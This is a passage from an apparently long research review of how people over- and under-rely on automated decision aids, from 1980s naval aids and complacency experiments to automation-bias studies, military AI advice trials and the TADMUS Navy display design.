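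The experiment also can't show which part of the aid changed the decisions. The unaided officers rated their regrets only at the end, so the rating exercise alone might have made the aided group more cautious. Sessions lasted about four hours with the aid and an hour and a half without it, and the extra thought might also have affected the decisions.

Christen and Samet did report how the aid performed on its own. Its recommendations were correct 51.6 percent of the time, while the officers who received them were correct 38.4 percent of the time. Their abstract gives the aid's advantage as 33 percent, which is the relative difference. The absolute difference is about 13 percentage points.

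Their table of recommendations and choices gives a smaller gap. It lists 120 recommendations, of which 55, or 46 percent, were correct. The officers rejected ten of those 55, and an officer rejected wrong advice and chose the right level only once. That leaves 46 correct decisions, or 38 percent, which matches the officers' reported score. The lower figure for the aid may therefore be the right one, which would make its relative advantage about 20 percent. By either figure, the officers rejected correct advice far more often than they corrected wrong advice, as the model by Lehner and colleagues would predict for users who can't tell good advice from bad.

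### Why researchers worried about ignored advice

Christen and Samet concluded that developers had to build users' confidence in such aids. They noted that people in a 1975 experiment had also often overruled an aid. They suggested giving users a record of success on difficult problems and teaching them more about the method. Neither step would necessarily help users recognize bad advice. In the peaceful scenarios, at least 80 percent of the aid's recommendations were wrong by the strict standard, so officers who simply trusted it more would have ordered more unnecessary alerts.

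Researchers of the period worried mostly about underreliance because people could easily refuse to use the aids. Adelman and colleagues wrote that most aids had failed to arouse enthusiasm. A user had to give an aid time and attention immediately, often under stress, while the benefit came later, was uncertain, and often went to someone else in the organization. A bored user might also rush through the analysis and miss errors. Developers had a commercial reason to see rejection as the main problem because they needed satisfied users, but the override counts show that rejection was a real problem.

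In *Analytic Procedures for Designing and Evaluating Decision Aids*, a study for the Navy, Miller, Morris and colleagues (1980) objected to treating advice as something to accept or reject. A commander often could not judge a program whose details he did not understand, and he lost useful information whether he rejected the aid or his own intuition. They proposed treating the aid as a special kind of expert whose opinion the commander weighs with other evidence. He would then lose less information, but he would still need to know how accurate the aid was and how much of its information he already had.

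Overreliance was a greater danger with systems that crews had to use. Miller and colleagues described the Naval Tactical Data System, which shared information about aircraft and missiles between ships. Enlisted operators interpreted incomplete radar signals and entered their conclusions, but the system could not record how sure they were. Other ships received the conclusions without the radar data, so a wrong guess could spread quickly, and its source was often hard to trace.

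### No verdict on real decisions

Fischer and colleagues could not say whether aids had improved real decisions, because there were no controlled trials in working commands, but they did have field evidence of savings and acceptance. One decision-analytic model compared four possible Army radio networks and reached the same result as an elaborate simulation, in a third of the time and at a tenth of the cost. Marine Corps officials reported that another model cut the work of evaluating combat readiness by about 75 percent, and the Corps adopted it.

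Intelligence offices had more trouble with the method. Analysts found likelihood ratios hard to estimate, partly because the evidence could itself cause the event they were predicting. Troops massing on the border between China and the Soviet Union, for example, might provoke an incident that led to war. Analysts at a major military headquarters tried a program that turned 120 warning signs into probabilities for several hostile actions, but they were uncomfortable with its exact figures. Fischer and colleagues could not tell whether the analysts distrusted the model or missed the "maneuvering room" that vague words had given them.

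A civilian study in the same review suggests that researchers could have measured more than they did. As part of their normal work, doctors recorded the probability of their leading diagnoses before and after an X-ray, and by July 1976 the study had about 8,000 such pairs. More than 90 percent of the X-rays changed the doctors' thinking. That does not prove the changes were improvements, but a command could have kept similar records to learn whether an aid influenced its staff at all.

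### Experts who do not compare options

In the mid-1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein challenged the assumption behind most of these aids, that commanders choose by comparing options. With money from the Army Research Institute, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points and found a commander comparing options at only 18 of them.

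Usually the commander recognized a familiar kind of situation and thought of one suitable action. He then imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it if he foresaw a problem. A program that asks a commander to rate four options and estimate probabilities interrupts this process. According to Klein, an aid should help people understand the situation. This idea influenced a Navy display built after the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner.

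Decision analysts could answer that the interviews showed how commanders decide but not how well. Klein and colleagues had no independent standard for the best action at each fire. Fischer and colleagues had already argued that experts know which information matters but are no better than students at combining it into probabilities. They also thought formal aids suited slow, important decisions rather than continuous control. A task force staff planning tomorrow's strike has hours to compare launch times, while a fire commander may have less than a minute.

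In a joint 2009 paper, Klein and Daniel Kahneman largely settled the question of when to trust expert intuition. They agreed that it deserves trust when a job has regular patterns and people get enough feedback to learn them. Fire commanders get that feedback by seeing how each fire responds, but intelligence officers rarely see a surprise attack, so they have much less opportunity to learn what one looks like.

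### AI planning aids in Air Force trials

The US Air Force began testing AI planning software with its battle managers in 2025, in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In one early experiment, software produced courses of action within seconds, while human planners took about 16 minutes. An Air Force general said that not all of the software's plans were viable.

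The Air Force reported better results from a later experiment. In it, 97 percent of the options from the best software were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of those from human planners, who took about 19 minutes.

These figures include something close to a baseline for the aid alone, which Siegel and Madden's headline figure did not. But they describe the best of several programs, and picking the best one after the test tends to overstate its performance. They also measure the options produced rather than the decisions made. A staff needs only one good plan, so a team with fewer viable options could still choose a better plan.

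The percentages do not show whether the scoring was independent, which depends on who judged the options and whether the judges knew which came from software. They also do not show how often officers passed over a sound machine option for a worse one of their own. Christen and Samet could count those cases because they had recorded each recommendation beside the officer's choice and knew the right answer.

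## Experiments on relying too much or too little on automation

The naval officers in Christen and Samet's trial rejected good advice. By the late 1980s, psychologists were more worried about pilots and plant operators who let automation run and did not notice when it went wrong. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take it off course until it ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected their automatic controllers. Experimenters can count how often people make each error, which accident reports can't show because nobody investigates the times when a crew catches the fault.

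### Steady automation and missed failures

In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while a program monitored the aircraft's systems and dealt with most malfunctions. When the program missed one, the person was supposed to notice and respond.

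NASA grants paid for this work. The group, based at the Catholic University of America, also wrote for the Navy. The group's *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* examined whether occasionally handing a task back to the pilot would restore the pilot's attention.

*A Framework of Automation Use*, an Army Research Laboratory report by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), describes an experiment in which participants used a program that detected malfunctions. For some participants, the program's reliability stayed constant, at 87.5 percent of malfunctions caught (14 of every 16) in one group and 56.25 percent (9 of every 16) in another. For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants noticed about 33 percent of the program's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82 percent when it varied. This difference appeared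 after about 20 minutes.

Surprisingly, when the program's reliability stayed constant, its level made no clear difference. People whose program missed seven of every 16 malfunctions were among the worst at noticing the failures, and about as inattentive as people whose program missed two. Frequent failures alone therefore don't keep people alert. In a follow-up paper, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman suggested that everyone started with the same trust in the program and that fluctuations in its reliability reduced that trust. They also found that making the failures more conspicuous did not help.

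In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Thackray and Touchstone had found something similar for the Federal Aviation Administration in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*. In their study, people with nothing else to do performed as well with a computer aid as without one.

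So boredom does not explain the effect. People attend to the tracking task because they see the error grow as soon as they neglect it, whereas looking away from the gauges has no visible effect until the program fails, and perhaps not even then. An employee who only reviews an AI system's work may monitor it well for half an hour, but few real supervisors have only one task.

### Trust and self-confidence

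If fluctuating reliability keeps people watchful by lowering their trust, their trust should predict how they use automation. Bonnie Muir, a psychologist who worked with Neville Moray, based her theory of trust in automation on research about trust between people. She proposed that people trust a machine when they find it predictable and dependable and have faith that it will work well in new situations. She expected trust to fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly. When she and Moray tested the theory with a simulated industrial plant, trust depended mostly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that didn't harm the plant's output.

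Lee and Moray then asked when people take back control. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, and could run each one automatically or by hand. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes the experiment as taking three days, with ten training trials and 50 experimental ones. Pump faults occurred on trials 26 and 40. Trust dropped after a fault, and the effect lasted several trials.

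Trust alone did not explain who switched to manual control, because a person who distrusts a controller may trust their own hands even less. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation that Moray supervised, combined the two. In outline, the model is:

automation use = *a* × (use on the last trial) + *b* × (trust − self-confidence) + *c* × (personal bias)

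The model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in people's use of the three controllers. Discussing the same research, Dzindolet and colleagues noted that participants rarely changed a setting during a session, even after a failure. Someone who never changes the setting is easy to predict from the last trial, so part of the model's success may come from habit rather than from trust driving use.

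Lee's fourth experiment is more directly relevant to complacency. It recorded which information people looked at, and they checked the automation more often when they did not trust it, as Singh and colleagues' explanation requires.

### Errors of missing and errors of following

With support from NASA's Ames Research Center, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation that gives recommendations as well as performing tasks. They introduced the term "automation bias" for relying on automated cues instead of searching carefully for information oneself. This bias produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not mention it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite better evidence against it.

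In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared students who flew a simulated mission with and without an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students also had gauges that were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

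Mosier and Skitka suggested that people may make these errors to save mental effort, because they treat the computer as an authority, or because they feel less responsible when the machine does part of the job. If people feel less responsible, making them answer for the result should reduce errors. In a second experiment with students, those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Holding students accountable for something else did not have this effect.

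In a 1998 simulator study, by contrast, telling professional pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This correlation doesn't show that feeling accountable made them check more, since careful pilots may be more likely to do both. Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that would have justified their decisions but had never been there. An organization that asks reviewers whether they checked an answer may therefore get sincere but false reports.

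A 1997 review by Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field the terms "misuse" (overreliance) and "disuse" (underreliance). They also used "abuse" to mean automating whatever is technically possible and leaving people the remaining tasks, without regard for how well people can do them. They argued that abuse by designers and managers promotes both misuse and disuse.

They traced much underreliance to false alarms, which designers cause when they ignore how rare the dangerous event is. Suppose an alarm detects 99 percent of faults and goes off by mistake in 1 percent of normal cases. If a fault is present in one case in 10,000, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false, and a crew that learns to ignore the alarm is responding to its experience. Dzindolet and colleagues cite work by James Bliss in which people were less likely to ignore an alarm after being told how trustworthy it was, though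 this helps only if the alarm is reliable.

### Students looking for a camouflaged soldier

The Army Research Laboratory worked with psychologists at Cameron University in Oklahoma and Appalachian State University on experiments that could measure both relying too much on automation and relying too little. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, each for three-quarters of a second. About half the slides contained a soldier in camouflage. A "contrast detector" also labeled each slide "present" or "absent".

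In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students viewed the slides with or without the detector. Students with the detector saw its answer before giving their own, and knew it was right about 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time. They were wrong 27 percent of the time when the detector was wrong and 13 percent when it was right. This pattern held at every level of reliability, and the researchers concluded that overreliance was more common than underreliance.

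That conclusion is about the chance of an error on a given slide, not the number of errors. If these are ordinary error rates and apply equally at each level, 200 slides would give the following results.

| Detector's accuracy | Errors from following wrong advice | Errors from rejecting right advice | Student's accuracy with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22 | 16 | 81% |
| 75% | 14 | 20 | 84% |
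| 90% | 5 | 23 | 86% |

With the best detector, rejecting correct advice would cause more than four times as many errors as following wrong advice, and the student would score four points lower than the detector alone. These figures are rough because the researchers used signal detection theory to calculate error rates from students' confidence ratings. Still, the same students could look overreliant by one measure and underreliant by the other.

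In another set of studies, students gave their own answer before seeing the detector's. At the end, they decided whether their own answers or the detector's would count on ten random slides, with each right answer earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Even among students who had just learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81 percent chose their own answers. In a related study by Moes and colleagues, 67 percent of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

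Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to timing, arguing that people rely on the detector's verdict if they see it early but not if they see it late. But students also faced different decisions in the two designs, and a student can take a hint on each slide and still refuse to hand over the whole job. The extra money was also trivial. A student who made 40 errors on 200 slides would raise expected winnings from $4.00 to $4.50 by choosing a detector that made 20.

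The students' written reasons suggest that accuracy was only part of the decision. In one experiment, nearly a quarter said they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others felt obliged to rely on their own work, and one wrote that rewards based on their own performance seemed fairer. This sense of obligation was more common when the advice came from another person (44 percent) than from the detector (17 percent).

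*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reported three experiments with nearly 275 students. It found that the students were biased toward relying on themselves, even though before the task they expected the automated detector to make about 14 errors in 200 slides and a human adviser to make about 46.

Three later studies, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), help explain the change. Students trusted the detector at first but came to distrust even a reliable one after they saw it make mistakes. Telling students why it might make mistakes prevented this, but also raised their trust and reliance even when the detector did not deserve them.

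Feedback did make students less likely to reject the detector when it showed them, after each slide or at the end, that the detector was outperforming them. This agrees with the experiments in which people used outcomes to learn how often an AI was right.

Dzindolet and colleagues expected that soldiers in combat would try so hard that overreliance might disappear. They cited interviews with Gulf War soldiers who had turned their automated systems off, but the experience of Patriot missile crews two years after the paper suggests that overreliance persists in combat. Their framework is also inconsistent about stakes. It predicts that severe penalties will sometimes cause underreliance, but also that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced underreliance in the student experiments. None of those experiments varied the stakes, so they can't show which prediction is right.

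### When is a missed failure complacency?

Moray, whose work had helped start the research on trust, objected to the way experimenters inferred complacency. A person with several tasks cannot look at everything at once, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. To call a person complacent, a researcher has to show that the person checked less often than the best strategy required.

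Suppose, for example, that 16 malfunctions arise every ten minutes and each stays visible for ten seconds. To be sure of seeing them all, a person must look at the gauges every ten seconds, or 60 times. If a program catches 14 of the malfunctions, the person makes 30 glances for each of the two that remain, compared with about nine glances for each of the seven that remain if the program catches only nine. If every glance makes the tracking a little worse, someone with the better program might be right to look only rarely and accept the misses.

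The argument defends people with reliable automation well, but it is weaker for the 1993 group whose program missed seven of 16 malfunctions. The varying program missed four or five of 16 on average, and people who used it checked enough to catch most of its failures. If that much checking was worthwhile for them, it was even more worthwhile for people whose program failed more often. The argument holds for the 1993 group only if people with varying automation checked too much, and detection rates alone can't rule that out.

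Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey replied in 2010 in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They accepted that researchers should compare people's checking with a standard instead of inferring it from missed failures, and pointed to newer experiments that did so. In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person had to inspect to confirm each diagnosis, so they could count how many the person skipped. People generally inspected too few. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

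This answers Moray's objection for that task, because the standard did not depend on whether anything went wrong. But the standard assumes that full verification was the right goal. A person who trusts a good aid and has other work to do might reasonably skip some readings, and deciding how many requires weighing the time saved against the harm from errors.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found both in experts and beginners. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. The finding about experts matters because much of the best-known evidence came from students, and a student in a half-hour session has no professional reputation to protect and no years of experience with the machine. Experience might make a person better at spotting errors,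 but a long record of success might also make checking seem pointless.

### Planting failures

Bahner and colleagues also tried to reduce complacency by letting some participants experience a few failures of the aid during training. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate complacency.

The same idea could work on the job. Suppose an AI system makes one mistake in 1,000 answers and a reviewer checks 200 answers a day. The reviewer will see a real mistake about once a week. If a supervisor plants two more each day, the reviewer will see about 11 a week, and after five weeks the supervisor can use the 50 planted mistakes to estimate what share the reviewer accepts. Airport security agencies do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

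The older experiments suggest some conditions for planting errors. The 1993 participants did not stay alert when failures came at a constant rate, so it would make sense to vary the rate. Reviewers should also hear about the planted errors they miss, because they can't learn from a failure they don't notice. Students who saw a detector's mistakes came to distrust even a reliable detector, so reviewers need to know which errors were planted. Otherwise a program meant to reduce overreliance could make them rely on the system too little. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to catch only planted ones.

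### West Point cadets and the public

Interest in these questions returned when armed forces began buying AI systems that identify targets. In a 2022 survey experiment, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among people with more. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who know AI well.

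Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each one. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

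On the easier aircraft, the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0 percent of all trials counted, including those where the advice was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when it was well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not, while the matched public changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

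Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often, in 45.1 percent of trials for the public and 44.4 percent for the cadets. These percentages are doubtful. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI's advice contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals of 1,592 and 516 trials are close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice that the design should produce, about 1,560 and 524. The count therefore seems to include trials in which people were right at first, the AI's advice matched their answer, and they kept it, which is not underreliance.

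A rough correction for how often each group's first answers were wrong suggests that the cadets were better than the public at using right advice as well as at resisting wrong advice. If half of the cadets' 516 trials had right advice, they switched to the right answer in 29 of those 258. Cadets classified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. If their first answers were as accurate here, about 59 of the 258 were wrong, and right advice corrected about half of them. The public classified only 52 percent correctly in practice, barely better than guessing, and the same calculation suggests that right advice corrected about one in five of their mistakes.

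Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' results, though they say they cannot prove it. Their data provide little evidence that AI knowledge was the cause, since background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in nationality, sex and motivation, and the surveys took place three years apart, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. The study therefore does not refute Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that training does not prevent automation bias.

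Both groups gave their own answer before seeing the advice. The Fort Sill students had stuck to their own judgment when they worked in that order. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because people could change their answers only when they received advice. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but Christen and Samet recorded how naval officers responded to right and wrong advice in 1980. The cadets are closer to the students in the older research than to those experienced officers.

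### Army aviators with four tasks at once

In an Army experiment, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested more experienced people, 17 active-duty aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators used a simulator derived from a NASA test battery to handle four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and answering communications. They could automate any task at any time, and the program also suggested doing so when their performance slipped. Each aviator did four five-minute trials, two with automation that was 70 percent reliable and two with automation that was 90 percent reliable.

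Aviators used the automation about equally in both conditions. This agrees with the Fort Sill experiment, where students relied on a 60 percent detector about as much as on a 90 percent one. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues also found that people did not rely more on an aid when it improved. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered even 70 percent good enough when they had so much else to do.

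Trust questionnaires did not predict how much the aviators used automation, either. That contradicts a simple reading of Lee and Moray, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Lee's model used the difference between trust and self-confidence, and the Army study did not measure self-confidence. The Army study also had few participants and gave them little time to learn how the automation behaved, while Lee and Moray's participants had three days.

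Workload and the kind of task mattered more. The aviators were more likely to accept the program's suggestion when they felt busier. They were also more likely to automate tracking and resource management on their own initiative. Scores rose by about one point for every additional 10 percent of the time that automation was on, but the aviators did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest this may be because they kept watching the automated tasks. The report has no measure of how many automation failures the aviators missed, and each trial lasted only a quarter of the time that complacency took to appear in 1993.

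## Experiments on how advice should be shown

Some students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment followed a faulty aid even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. Changing what the aid displays might help such people more than telling them to be careful. An aid for identifying aircraft can describe the situation ("descending, no answer to radio calls"), which researchers call a status display, or give a conclusion ("hostile, prepare to fire"), which they call a recommendation or command display.

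### Describe the situation or name the action

In 1990, William Crocoll and Bruce Coury compared status information with recommendations in a laboratory task in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some participants saw status information, some saw a recommendation, some saw both, and a control group worked without an aid. All three kinds of help worked about equally well when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, performance suffered least among the people who saw only status information.

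In a later Army-funded experiment (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had people match enemy targets with friendly units under time pressure. One version of the aid listed the relevant information. Three others went further toward a decision, and the one that went furthest named a single best match. When the aid was right 80 percent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more in the three decision versions than in the information version. When it was right only 60 percent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy in all four versions. People evidently relied less on recommendations that failed often, so the difference between the two kinds of display was clearer with the more reliable aid.

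Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder found the same pattern with 27 pilots in a civilian study, *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice could form on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Accurate information from either display helped. Inaccurate information made pilots do worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays. A status display is therefore less harmful when the aid is wrong, but it can still mislead.

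A recommendation may still be the better choice if the aid is very reliable. Suppose, using invented figures, that people shown a recommendation are right in 95 percent of cases when the aid is right and 50 percent when it is wrong, while people shown a status display are right in 92 and 75 percent. The recommendation then gives better results only if the aid is right more than about 89 percent of the time. Crocoll and Coury found no such advantage for recommendations when the aid was right, but reading a recommendation takes less time than interpreting the evidence, and in air defense a correct answer may be useless if it comes too late.

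### Target cues that hide other targets

An aid can also mislead people without making any mistakes. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested a simulated helmet display that pointed an arrow at some targets. Sixteen people, half of them Army personnel, searched hilly terrain shown on the walls of a small room. Tanks always had an arrow, soldiers never did, and land mines had one half the time.

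In one trial in ten, a nuclear device also appeared near a tank or a soldier. It never had an arrow. The experimenters made it stand out more from the terrain than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

People found mines cued by an arrow much faster than uncued ones, with no loss of accuracy. But they found the nuclear device only 53 percent of the time when it was near a cued tank, compared with 72 percent when it was near an uncued soldier. Every arrow had pointed at a real target, so correct advice about something less important made people miss the device more often.

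Part of the loss may have come from ending each trial when the first target was reported, which gave people whom an arrow led quickly to a tank less time to notice anything else. That weakens the claim that the arrow narrowed their attention, but a scout who stops searching after finding a tank still misses the device. Yeh and colleagues also fixed the arrows and other symbols to the terrain instead of the screen. This helped people notice the device, but the improvement was statistically reliable only when the device was beside an uncued soldier, where there was no arrow to distract people.

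In a follow-up, 16 military personnel flew a simulated unmanned aircraft with cues that were either always right or right 75 percent of the time. The less reliable cues helped less with expected targets but also drew less attention away from unexpected ones. In the Navy-funded *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), Warden, Wickens and colleagues studied imperfect cues on modern headsets. The cues usually helped but were sometimes too persuasive. Software that highlights suspicious parts of an AI system's work could likewise draw a human reviewer's attention away from the parts it leaves unmarked.

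### Alarms that show how sure the machine is

Sorkin, who had worked out with Woods how to set an alarm's threshold, also tested alarms with several levels. In 1988, he, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while deciding whether sets of four numbers came from a "signal" or "no signal" condition. An automatic monitor used colors or a synthetic voice to indicate how likely a signal was. These "likelihood alarms" helped people divide their attention between the tasks. People used the extra information in their decisions, and it did not necessarily add to the demands on their attention.

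In the earlier example, there are 1,000 events and the operator has time to check only 60 alarms. A graded alarm could help there because it uses the strict and lenient thresholds at once, showing red for readings that pass the strict one and yellow for those that pass only the lenient one.

| Alarm | Number raised | Share that are real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Red | about 32 | 31% |
| Yellow | about 140 | 5% |

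The operator can check every red alarm and then 28 of the yellow ones. Under the same assumptions, total harm falls to about 103, compared with 112 for the strict setting and about 155 for the lenient one. The gain over the strict setting is small because the operator still has no time for most of the yellow alarms.

Grading alerts into levels may not make up for having too many of them, because a yellow alert can still interrupt someone who decides to ignore it. Colcombe's dissertation, supervised by Wickens, compared two-level and three-level alerts for people who had to detect conflicts while doing other tasks. Aids with more false alarms made people worse at tracking and at remembering things, and the extra level did not offset the harm from a lower alert threshold.

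In 2006, Sarter and John McGuirl used the same icing task to test a display that showed changes in the aid's confidence. Among the thirty instructor pilots who took part, those who saw continually updated confidence information had fewer stalls than the others. The updates arrived while pilots could still change their response, and the pilots who saw them were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working.

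AI researchers have tried the same idea with confidence scores. In a 2020 experiment, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing a model's confidence in each prediction helped people judge when to trust it, but did not improve the decisions people and the model made together. They suggested that people also need knowledge the model lacks, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not give them a better one. Lehner and colleagues had raised the same problem about expert systems and users who share the same knowledge.

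### Knowing how the aid works

In a 1987 experiment on expert systems, Lehner and Zirk varied whether users understood how the program reached its conclusions and whether it solved problems the way they did. Even a rough understanding improved results overall and let users benefit from a program whose method differed from their own. Users without that understanding did worse when the methods differed.

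This qualifies the common advice to make a machine reason like its users, which also makes the machine and its users more likely to make the same mistakes. An organization might be able to keep a program that reasons differently from its users if a short lesson in the program's method gives them some basis for judging when to reject its advice. However, Lehner and Zirk's program followed fixed rules that its designers could describe, and users cannot get a comparably accurate summary of how a large language model reaches an answer.

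### TADMUS, a Navy display that sets out the evidence

The Navy put several of these ideas into one display under its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress program (TADMUS), which the Office of Naval Research funded through the 1990s. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes the program as a response to two opposite errors: the frigate *Stark* did not fire on an aircraft that attacked it, and the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. An aid that only made crews quicker or slower to fire would have made one error less likely and the other more likely.

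Near a coast, much of the evidence about an aircraft is consistent with it being either harmless or a threat. Hutchins and colleagues gave altitude as an example. Crews generally regarded an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly between those altitudes. An officer with complete data would use about a dozen such clues and would also need to know how they were changing.

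With existing equipment, crews had to rely on memory for much of this work. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) described simulator sessions in which experienced crews confused track 7003 with track 7033, or remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first assessment of an aircraft regardless of later information.

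Earlier interviews and observations suggested that the officers worked much like Klein's fire commanders. In 87 percent of the exchanges about what was happening, they matched events to situations they knew, and in 12 percent they built a story to explain evidence that did not fit. They almost always chose actions by recognizing a tactic that suited the rules of engagement. The designers therefore chose to support these habits and leave the decision to the officers.

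*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, also drew on research on status displays. It cited Crocoll and Coury for the principle that officers must be able to verify a recommendation when mistakes are so serious. It took from Anthony Andre and Christopher Wickens the related argument that someone who receives a command has to reason backward from the action to the situation that would justify it. A finding from a laboratory study of aircraft identification thus reached a Navy prototype within about six years.

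The prototype had six parts:

- A summary gave an aircraft's current speed, course and altitude, and whether the program considered it a threat.
- A history plotted its movements and showed whether it was within range to fire on the ship.
- A response manager showed the planned actions, such as warnings or jamming, and the earliest and latest useful time for each.
- A "basis for assessment" panel listed the evidence behind the program's reading.
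- A comparison panel showed how well the aircraft matched typical threats and non-threats.
- A priority list showed which aircraft needed attention first.

The most unusual part, the basis for assessment, listed the evidence for and against each reading of an aircraft and the assumptions an officer would have to accept. For example, to treat an aircraft as a threat, an officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon, and could send a friendly aircraft to check. The panel also showed what information was missing. Hutchins and colleagues cited a study by Martin Tolcott and Marvin in which Army intelligence analysts were less inclined to favor confirming evidence when displays explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions.

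The panel could also help with a problem from the experiments on confidence, where some people who were supposed to list reasons against their answers mostly wrote reasons in favor. The panel listed the contrary evidence, so an officer did not have to think of it. But the program could list only evidence it had, and its designers had decided in advance which conclusions each item supported.

The prototype did more than display status, since its summary included a verdict and its response manager named actions. Hutchins and colleagues described the response manager as a mixture because it also showed why an action was timely. In an experiment on such lists of actions, officers trained in air warfare saw snapshots of a situation with different sets of possible responses. They tended to order whatever responses were listed, and highly experienced officers did so as much as others. Their ratings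 of the threat did not change, which suggests that a list of options can influence what people do without changing how they assess the situation.

### What the tests with officers measured

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the new display with eight expert teams, focusing on the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's combat. Each team went through four simulated peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous contacts and little time. They had the display in two scenarios and only their usual equipment in the other two. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor either condition.

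With the display, teams identified more of the critical contacts early in the scenario, took more defensive actions against imminent threats, and needed fewer messages to clarify what was happening. All three differences were significant. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers looking at the display 66 percent of the time.

None of those three gains measures how many neutral aircraft teams wrongly treated as hostile. More defensive action against real threats would have helped the *Stark*, but the *Vincennes* needed a display that prevented action against a harmless aircraft. The test also could not show which part of the prototype helped. Clearer labels and an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing might have produced much of the improvement, even if the lists of evidence contributed nothing.

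The comparison panel was meant to support matching, which the earlier research had identified as the officers' main way of assessing a situation. But the officers disliked the panel and did not use it as intended, so the Navy dropped it from the next version. Some officers did find it useful for looking up details about an aircraft's radar without having to ask another crew member. Experts who recognize patterns quickly may want better data more than they want a program to do the matching.

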